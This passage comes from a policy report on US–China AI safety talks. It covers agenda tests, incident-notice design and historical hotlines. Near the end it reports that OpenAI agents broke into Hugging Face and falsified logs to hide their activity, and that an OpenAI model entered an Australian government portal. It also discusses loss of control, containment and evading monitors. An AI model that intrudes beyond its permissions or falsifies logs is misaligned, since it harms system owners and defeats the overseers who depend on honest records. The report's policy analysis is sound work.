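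Scientists could also lead, as they did on the American side at Geneva in 1958. They could compare testing methods without first settling a political dispute, but Chinese institutes would need permission to talk frankly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said at the same October discussion that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

A workable arrangement would probably combine these groups. Asia Society expects a layered system to develop over at least one to two years, in which technical bodies compare evaluations under political supervision. Bessent and He could give instructions and settle disputes, as Kissinger and Dobrynin did during SALT, while a standing group of testers and regulators met more often. But if a Treasury team reached an understanding without CAISI or the Energy Department, it would risk repeating Kissinger's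 mistake of negotiating without his experts.

Such a group would need a few permanent staff to keep records and prepare meetings. Velasco and colleagues recommend a small core team that stays in place as summit hosts change. They warn that housing a full secretariat in an existing organisation can damage trust, citing the OECD, of which China is not a member. Two governments could avoid this problem by each appointing a commissioner and deputy, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972. This would be cheap, and it would give officials someone to call when a minister changed jobs or a meeting did not take place.

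### Should companies be in the room?

Private developers know things about frontier models that neither government can find out alone. Asia Society says the deepest expertise is in small teams inside the leading laboratories. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that companies need to take part in international talks because a few of them control most frontier models, data and computing power. Velasco and colleagues also argue for including the laboratories, which would have to carry out much of what governments agreed.

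There is some evidence that companies from rival countries will make commitments together. At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But telling a competitor about an accident is much harder than signing a public pledge.

Other forums now give executives a prominent role. France invited the heads of several AI companies to the G7 leaders' lunch in June 2026, and in July a new UN-backed commission brought technology executives together with heads of state. According to Tanner and colleagues, the lunch covered regulation, networks and infrastructure, while the commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Chief executives are reasonable participants for these subjects, but a discussion of how a model behaved during a test would need the engineers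 who ran the test.

Companies also have good reasons not to be candid. A developer might play down an accident that could lead to new rules or drive customers to a rival. Officials might also speak less freely in front of the developer, especially if they wanted to discuss sanctions against it or ask whether it had told the truth. Beijing already tends to see American laboratories as part of the national security establishment, and Asia Society says their close cooperation with Washington reinforces that perception.

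Camelli and de Mooij raise a different concern, that smaller states could end up negotiating with companies as well as governments. This is less of a problem in talks between the two host states, the United States and China, since both have legal power over their developers. It would become more serious if they invited other governments and let their own companies stay.

Full membership would therefore give companies too much influence, but excluding them would leave officials to guess at technical answers. Governments could question developers before a session and call in engineers for particular subjects. In the October discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested one such subject, how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that actually contain a model. The engineers could answer that question and leave before officials discussed a specific incident.

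This arrangement still depends on what companies choose to disclose. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe complained that outsiders see little of the laboratories' unpublished internal safety work. They suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell institutions and evaluators. Each host state would have to require the second kind of disclosure under its own laws, because a company can withhold facts from officials at an international meeting as easily as at home.

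### Secrecy and the objection to a great-power club

Camelli and de Mooij argue that if small clubs write the rules for AI, those rules will reflect the power of their members. They count 118 countries outside existing international initiatives on AI governance. They also report, citing the International Telecommunication Union, that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Most governments therefore depend on companies from two countries whose talks they cannot attend.

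A restricted dialogue can leave excluded states without information they need, even if it imposes no rules on them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded into an Australian government portal. Australia is not in the American–Chinese dialogue, so Canberra would not have been warned through a channel that connected only Washington and Beijing.

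China says the United Nations should have the central role in AI governance. This is partly about fairness, but it also suits Beijing, which presents itself to developing countries as an open partner rather than a member of an exclusive club. Chinese officials see no contradiction in also talking to Washington.

The United States is less interested in a universal forum. It sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, and in November Trump spoke against any "globalist" regulation of AI. His opposition makes it hard to place an American–Chinese core formally inside a UN process.

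The UN dialogue could not replace the bilateral talks. The General Assembly designed it as an annual two-day exchange without negotiations, and Camelli and de Mooij note that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments can use it to learn what others want and to hear scientific findings. But they cannot use it to bind an American or Chinese developer, and a delegate would be unwise to describe a serious software weakness in front of so many governments and companies.

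Some defenders of the United Nations accept this division of labour. One participant in the forum described by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing bodies rather than creating new frameworks. Other participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. On this view, bilateral talks could make the UN more useful if the two countries shared some of the results with it.

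China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, also has a legitimacy problem. Participants in the same forum pointed out that it had no Western signatories and few African ones, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Some worried that it and Pax Silica would reinforce the division of AI governance into two camps.

The two governments can keep some information about their meetings confidential and publish the rest. They have strong reasons to keep incident details and test results confidential, since criminals could exploit them and officials would otherwise say less. There is much less reason to withhold the date of a meeting, the agencies that attended or an agreed definition of an incident. Publishing these would reveal no weakness in any model, and other governments would at least know whom to ask for a warning.

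## Agenda: what rivals can discuss without giving up an advantage

Governments sometimes gain by helping a rival avoid an accident. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Soviet government also controlled its own arsenal, so it could use what it learned.

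### A test for agenda items

The locks met three conditions that a subject for an AI dialogue should also meet:

1. Both sides lose if the thing goes wrong.
2. Talking about it reveals little that helps the rival.
3. Each government can act on the result at home.

On 16 September 2026, days before he met He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" of AI with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A risk that threatens both countries can still be a poor subject for talks if describing it reveals too much or if the officials in the room can do nothing about it.

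Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, write that participants in talks about advanced AI may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their own country's AI can do. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint technical work can give a rival the chance to plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* instead looks for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, then sets aside topics that are too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. This is a good way to avoid a quarrel at the first meeting. But two governments can describe a danger in similar words and still be unable to discuss it safely, so the three conditions are a useful second check.

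| Subject | Do both lose? | Does talking reveal little? | Can both act at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons capabilities reaching non-state groups | Yes | Test design, yes; results, no | Yes, until a developer publishes the model |
| Testing before release | Mostly | Procedures, yes; scores, no | China by registration; the US mainly by consent |
| Loss of control | Yes | Containment, mostly; training methods, less so | Partly |
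| Security of model weights | Only if a third party steals them | General standards, yes | Partly |
| Pace of automated AI research | Disputed | No | Neither has shown the will |

### Weapons capabilities and non-state groups

A terrorist group that used a model to make a pathogen could harm both countries, whichever one the model came from. After the September summit, Bessent said future discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. China's national cybersecurity standards committee lists nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber misuse in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updated in September 2025. Asia Society considers this framework the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks.

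In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang reports that researchers at Tsinghua University think the two countries could fruitfully discuss using AI against crime and terrorism. This differs from keeping AI away from terrorists, and if the agenda item is loosely worded, the two delegations could prepare to discuss different topics.

The second condition is hard to meet, as a test for biological misuse shows. Suppose American evaluators want to know whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They write 200 questions, some on general virology and some on the practical steps where amateurs usually fail. They also prompt the model in several ways, since it may perform below its ability if prompted carelessly. The model answers 85 per cent of the general questions correctly, but only 20 per cent of those on one production step.

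Chinese experts could learn a lot from the design of this test without seeing its questions. The Americans could explain how they divided the task into stages, how many attempts they gave the model, whether they compared it with people using a search engine, and who reviewed the answers.

Rivals could not safely share the questions from their tests of dangerous capabilities, because these identify the steps where amateurs fail and could help an amateur prepare. The results would show a Chinese developer where the American model was strong, and if they leaked, criminals would learn which model to use. Prompting methods are also sensitive because they can improve a model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products. They also point out that a numerical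 test of a dangerous capability gives anyone trying to develop it a way to measure progress.

The two sides could use harmless material to check whether their procedures match. If both teams marked the same 100 answers to ordinary chemistry questions and agreed on 95 of them, they would know their marking was comparable. They would still not know whether the other side's real questions were hard enough to identify a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test questions private, which might eventually reduce this uncertainty.

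In one case, American agencies have already separated the method, which can be shared, from the content, which stays secret. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and Anthropic developed software filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions. Asia Society reports that other developers are learning the method through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, while the government's tests of Anthropic's models are classified. Sharing a method with China, however, is much harder than sharing it with other AI companies.

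Cyber capabilities are harder to discuss than biological ones because both governments use them. A model that finds software flaws helps an intelligence service as well as a criminal gang. Asia Society lists cybersecurity among the risks the two countries could discuss first, but warns that Chinese operations against American infrastructure make the subject particularly sensitive. The American order of June 2026 classifies the benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, so American officials could not share even the threshold at which a model starts to worry them.

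Both governments can put pressure on a developer before it releases a model. China's best-known models are open-weight, so Chinese regulators would have to act before release. An exchange about biological misuse would therefore be most useful if it influenced what Chinese developers tested before releasing their models.

### Testing models before release

Bessent has already named pre-release testing as a subject for the dialogue, and China's regulators require security assessments. In his commentary for Caixin, Abiri argues that the dialogue should take up testing next, because a notification system is used only after something has gone wrong.

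The two governments could compare written procedures that state which dangers a developer should test for, how long before release to test, who should do the testing, and when a modified model needs new tests. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared procedures and verification research the two less difficult areas for rivals to cooperate on. They think procedures are less difficult because they mostly record what both sides already know, but that cooperating on the tests themselves is harder.

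*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting of scientists, is more optimistic. It includes certain risk evaluations among the subjects that offer little competitive edge, and compares them to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information while competing for customers. The comparison works well for procedures but is less convincing for the tests, because a good test can show a competitor how to get more out of a model, whereas a report on a faulty door does not help a competitor build a faster aircraft.

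Each side would need to keep secret its unreleased models' scores and any known weaknesses in their safeguards. This creates a dispute over access. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers see access to a system as necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, while officials in Washington can easily interpret that as pressure to share sensitive technology. The two governments could avoid the dispute by comparing test procedures and then testing only their own models, but each would have to take the other's word for the results.

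Testing also takes time, which matters in a race. If American developers gave their government the full 30 days of pre-release access it asks for, and Chinese developers did not wait, the delay could use up a quarter of the four-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones. The actual loss would be smaller, since a company can prepare a product while officials test it. But each government still has some reason to prefer strict testing in the other country and quick testing in its own.

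Shared standards can also favour whoever writes them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. A Chinese or American delegate might suspect that a testing standard written by the other country would suit that country's laboratories.

### Loss of control over autonomous systems

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Neither government would gain from such an accident, because a system its owner cannot direct also endangers the owner.

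The US and Chinese governments have both publicly acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both signed, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). China's 2025 framework addresses loss of control. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject after the September summit, and Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

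Asia Society expects loss of control to reach the agenda only "in the most optimistic scenario". One difficulty is that companies hold the relevant evidence. Another is that states can agree in one sentence that humans should stay in control, but explaining how a particular system escaped its restrictions means describing both the system and the restrictions.

Matt Sheehan suggested isolated test environments as a subject. Engineers could also discuss how to monitor an agent that is running many tasks at once and how to shut it down. Bucknall and colleagues find that working together to evaluate such monitoring and control systems does not seem to carry the same risks as working together to evaluate models. Each side would still want to keep unrepaired flaws secret, because a rival that knew what a monitoring system missed could hide an attack from it.

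Rivals would give away less by discussing how to contain a model than by discussing how to train it to follow instructions, because models that follow instructions better are also better products. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. This technique makes models both safer and more useful, so a developer that shared an improved version with a competitor would give up a commercial advantage.

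Beijing could use the results to make containment a condition of its security assessments, while Washington would mostly have to persuade its developers to adopt it. The two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel, and discussing how agents escape would help them decide which escapes to report through it.

### Security of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights (the parameters that open-weight developers publish) can run the model without its developer's permission and remove many of its safeguards.

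The American and Chinese governments would both lose if a criminal group stole the weights of a powerful closed model. But if a Chinese intelligence service stole an American model, China would gain, at least in the short term. The two governments therefore share an interest only in preventing theft by third parties. Even then, American security officials would have trouble discussing how to stop criminals without revealing how they protect against Chinese intelligence, since the same security measures have to stop both.

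Bessent came closest to this subject in May, when he spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors. The Chinese accounts of the September talks mention only AI's risks and benefits.

The two countries could still work on general standards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest specifications for secure hardware and ways for a third party to check, without seeing the weights, that a developer has taken appropriate precautions. They point to international encryption standards, which countries developed together while keeping their own systems secret. Officials would not describe the layout of a particular site, name the staff with access or list attempted break-ins.

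*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that any system for sharing security information define in advance what is in scope. Its examples of suitable material include incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and failures specific to AI. It also calls for enforceable rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. Nobody could enforce such rules between Washington and Beijing, so the list of suitable material would have to be shorter. A vulnerability might qualify, but only after its owner and other developers had fixed it.

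This subject also matters less to Chinese developers who give their weights away. It would matter more to them if they kept more of their best models closed.

### The pace of automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help develop the next generation. If these systems take over most of that work, progress could outpace safety testing. Both governments might lose from such an acceleration, but the one that reached it first might also expect to gain an enormous advantage, so they do not clearly meet even the first condition.

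*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that major powers tell each other where their main AI data centres are and give updates on the capabilities of their internal models. This is meant to build trust for a later verification system and to help each state judge whether its rival is close to something catastrophic. Locations would be easier to disclose, because large sites are visible from space. Capability updates would reveal exactly how far ahead or behind a country was, which is what its competitors most want to know.

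Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The last step would require governments, and a dialogue between the two host states would be an obvious place to start.

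Amodei had expressed a similar view months earlier. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), he and the head of Google DeepMind both said in a conversation at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

A simple example explains their doubts. Suppose China is four months behind and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If the United States alone paused for four months, China would catch up. If both countries halved their speed, China would need eight months instead of four to reach today's American level. China may therefore want to catch up before it accepts any limit, as the Soviet Union did with missiles.

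Neither government has endorsed a slowdown. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he opposed any measure to "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the same meeting, Xi spoke more favourably about safety and called for human control and closer coordination, but he did not call for slower development. China also objects strongly to the American chip restrictions, which are meant to hold it back.

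Not all American politicians agree with Trump. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

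A less ambitious conversation might be possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests surveying experts in both countries about which risks they see and which methods of addressing them are most promising. It also asks companies to set out sufficient conditions for continuing development. Many companies already state necessary conditions, such as a test a model must pass before release. A sufficient condition is stronger because it describes the evidence that would make further development acceptable. Officials could compare such conditions without disclosing how fast their laboratories were moving. Any future limit would also need these conditions so that both sides knew when it would end.

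### Chip controls

China will probably raise American chip controls whether or not they are on the agenda. On 20 November Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, Reuters reported. He added that there had been few Chinese orders. Two Chinese ministries opposed the restrictions on remote access that Washington had issued four days earlier, according to Global Times. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported.

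A serious argument for including the controls is that computing power largely determines how fast each country can develop AI. Chinese officials could fairly ask why they should discuss the pace of research but not the policy that most affects their own pace. Including the controls would also give Beijing a reason to attend. A Chinese delegation that heard only American warnings about misuse might conclude, as in Geneva in 2024, that the talks offered it little. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over the new restrictions to keep relations from getting worse.

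Past talks give a reason to leave chip controls off the agenda. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, official talks tend to stall on technology restrictions and sanctions instead of addressing common risks. Chip controls also fail the first condition, because Washington imposes them to keep its lead, and officials cannot reduce a shared danger by discussing a policy that one side intends as a disadvantage for the other.

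The trade consultations are a better place for this dispute. Negotiators there can offer tariff cuts, farm purchases and critical minerals in exchange for concessions on chips, whereas safety officials could offer only safety measures. If they did, Beijing could withhold a test for biological misuse until Washington approved more chips. Beijing can still link the two subjects, especially while Bessent and He Lifeng lead both sets of talks. But a separate agenda would at least let the technical experts continue working while their superiors argued.

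The AI dialogue could make a narrow exception for counting chips. If the two governments ever wanted to limit large training runs, they would have to discuss how many chips each side had and where they were. That discussion would not require Washington to sell any chips.

### Copying models by distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies and officials object when a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to copy its abilities without permission.

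American officials could argue that copying a model is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The copy may acquire some of the original's skills without the original developer's filters and monitoring. If the copier then publishes the weights, criminals can use those skills too, and both countries are worse off.

If American officials raised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, Chinese officials would probably hear an accusation of theft. The two governments do not share an interest in stopping distillation, because the side doing the copying gains from it. Any detailed complaint would also reveal how American companies detect suspicious questions, which would help others avoid detection.

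In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyber operations "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* argues that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Talks on distillation could fail over the same problem, since a question that a developer asks in order to copy a model can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer.

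ChinaTalk recommends beginning with the most tractable areas, perhaps through a working group on one or two of them. Distillation would be a poor choice for that group, but experts could still discuss its safety consequences, including how to test whether a model has lost safeguards after training on another model's answers. They could study this using models that each country had built and distilled on its own.

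## Crisis channels and notice of AI incidents

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Rival governments have dealt with similar questions several times since 1963, with mixed results.

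### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. The line outlived the Soviet Union. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about online interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

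Leaders cannot write to each other about every missile test, so in September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes them as an always-open channel for messages about arms control agreements. An American directive of February 1988, quoted by the State Department, called for a "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private means" of sending the kinds of notices both sides had agreed on.

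Watch officers at the American centre work around the clock and translate messages in six languages, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. The messages they handle include notices of missile launches and reports of international cyber incidents (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*). The United States and Russia added cyber incidents to the channel in 2013. Daily messages under New START gave the staff plenty of practice with the forms before relations broke down.

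Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks short standard messages of this kind could push both governments to settle technical and organisational questions about AI. She points out that the main weakness of the comparison is that governments own the missiles whose launches they report, while private companies develop frontier AI. Some recent break-ins by AI models became known only because the companies reported them.

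### The naval agreement of 1972

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber. It was one of many dangerous encounters that decade. Ships also bumped each other, and aircraft rehearsed attacks. The United States had proposed talks on the problem two months before the crash, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

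The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. It prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, aerobatics over them and shining lights at their bridges. Each navy had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and officers met every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

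Soviet negotiators had wanted the text to specify minimum distances. The Americans insisted on general rules of conduct, and the two sides never settled the point, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. This left a lot for the yearly meeting to sort out.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, cites another author's figures showing that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. He adds that nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them. But the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history by David Winkler, mentions only "over 300 reportable incidents" since 1972, including encounters with China. At 40 a year, the American and Soviet navies alone would have passed 300 in eight years. Either the number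 kept falling steeply or the two counts define an incident differently. It is fairly clear that incidents declined, but not by how much.

The yearly review continued through some tense periods. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of eight incidents involving the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship they had sent to observe a Soviet exercise. The US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the review was the place to seek redress and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish outings (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

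In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. The US Navy protested through the agreement, and the American fleet commander, quoted in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), said the interference stopped. The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected.

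Most of these accounts come from American participants, who had reason to think well of their own meetings. One of them, Captain Edward Melanson, gave a less flattering explanation for the Soviet navy's cooperation. He thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

The agreement did not stop Russian attack aircraft from making low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in April 2016. The reviews have sometimes lapsed for several years. The two sides also missed the 2020 review because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy.

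### The maritime agreement with China and the unanswered calls

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air but did not include detailed rules of conduct like those in the 1972 agreement.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered, as they had in 1999 after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The maritime agreement gave the two militaries a forum to discuss the collision, but they did not hold their special meeting in Guam until September.

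A separate line between the two defence establishments has not worked much better. Officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left the line unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Beijing never formally suspended the line, but it did suspend the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit. The talks resumed twenty months later, in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

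Naval agreements can also fail to cover the vessels that cause incidents. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels stopped in front of an American surveillance ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo found that civilian agencies, rather than the Chinese navy, were responsible for most interference with American ships and aircraft from 2005 to 2009. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered those agencies. An AI channel limited to systems that governments operate would have a similar but larger gap, because companies run most frontier models.

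Military contacts were fairly frequent in November 2026. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. From 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, naval officers and other officials held the annual maritime meeting in Shanghai and agreed on topics for 2027. They also reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times.

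The two militaries were still working on a memorandum on accident prevention. Progress had been slow because American officials held differing views, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. Published accounts of the militaries' meetings cover ships, aircraft and crisis communication in general, so the AI channel would need its own procedures.

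### An AI incident notice, step by step

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement. The two states would use it to define incidents, agree on procedures for notice and review incidents afterwards. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for urgent technical facts. A design drawing on both would have to begin inside the company whose system caused the problem.

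No American federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to inform regulators. Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but many of the country's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

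Each country could require its developers to report to one named agency within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. A company should not face a penalty for an early report that turns out to be wrong. Aviation investigates near misses on a similar no-blame principle. The company could still be liable for the incident itself, which would partly answer Al-Sayed's concern that talks between governments let developers avoid responsibility.

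Karson and Koh argue that the two governments should start building the channel before their domestic reporting systems are mature. This is sensible because agreeing on the forms and contacts will take time, though each government will be able to share only the information it has.

The agency applies a threshold. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different thresholds for notice of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested notice whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

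If incidents must be reported only after they cause harm, the report can come too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but not know what the thieves do next. World Health Organization rules avoid this problem for diseases such as smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case immediately.

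Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. Under their framework, an incident goes to international attention immediately if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals its weights, or if the developer loses control of it. When they applied the full criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged ricin plot that the paper describes as a near miss, so even a framework designed to catch danger before harm occurs can fail to catch some of it.

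For the American–Chinese channel, a short list of events that always require notice would be easier to apply than a general definition:

- an AI agent enters a government system or critical infrastructure in the other country without permission;
- a large group of agents breaks into any network there;
- a non-state group steals the weights of a frontier model;
- AI interferes with nuclear command systems, in which case the message should also go straight to the leaders.

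Related events should count together. European rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Without such a rule, an agent could probe hundreds of minor websites and never trigger a notice.

**A duty officer sends the first message.** Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government with minutes to decide whether the other side intended the interference. The officer therefore has to send the first message before anyone has established the cause. The message could state when the incident began, which systems it affected, which network addresses the AI agent used, whether the agent was still running and whom to call. The officer should mark each item as confirmed or suspected.

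A written form in both languages would avoid the 48-hour wait for a telephone call. The officer who receives it should be able to acknowledge it without political approval. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which has experience running a risk reduction centre, could send and receive the messages with technical support from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could do the same with help from the Cyberspace Administration. Neither lead agency runs the AI dialogue, so Bessent and He Lifeng would have to give up some control over the channel.

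Technical staff could send a second message within a day, correct any errors in the first, and report when the developer had stopped the agent. The incident would then go to a regular review, as naval incidents did after 1972. Smaller accidents and near misses could go to that review without an urgent notice.

**Both sides protect sensitive detail.** A notice need not describe training methods and should leave out software flaws that others have not yet fixed. The governments could also adopt the confidentiality rule of the old Standing Consultative Commission. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

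Data that an AI agent has copied would be harder to handle. If an American AI agent copied files from a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would want the developer to delete the files, while American intelligence agencies might want to read them first. The notice should state what the agent took and who holds it, though Beijing would have little way to check this.

### Testing the design on two incidents

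In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA called a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A month earlier, also during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

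Neither incident involved a Chinese system. If both targets had been in China, whether Washington sent a notice would have depended heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Only if the damage was costly | No |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Doubtful | No |
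| Developer loses control, with or without harm (Gomez and colleagues) | Yes | Probably |
| The short list above | Yes, as a large group of agents | Yes, as a government system |

A threshold based on harm would probably not have covered the Australian case, even though officials could mistake a foreign AI model inside a government health system for espionage. Triolo's threshold would have covered both cases, but it could also produce many notices about trivial websites.

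Timing is a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even if OpenAI had reported its discovery at once, the notice would have arrived a week after the attack ended. During that week, the victim would have known only that hundreds of coordinated intruders had falsified logs, which looks much like a deliberate operation.

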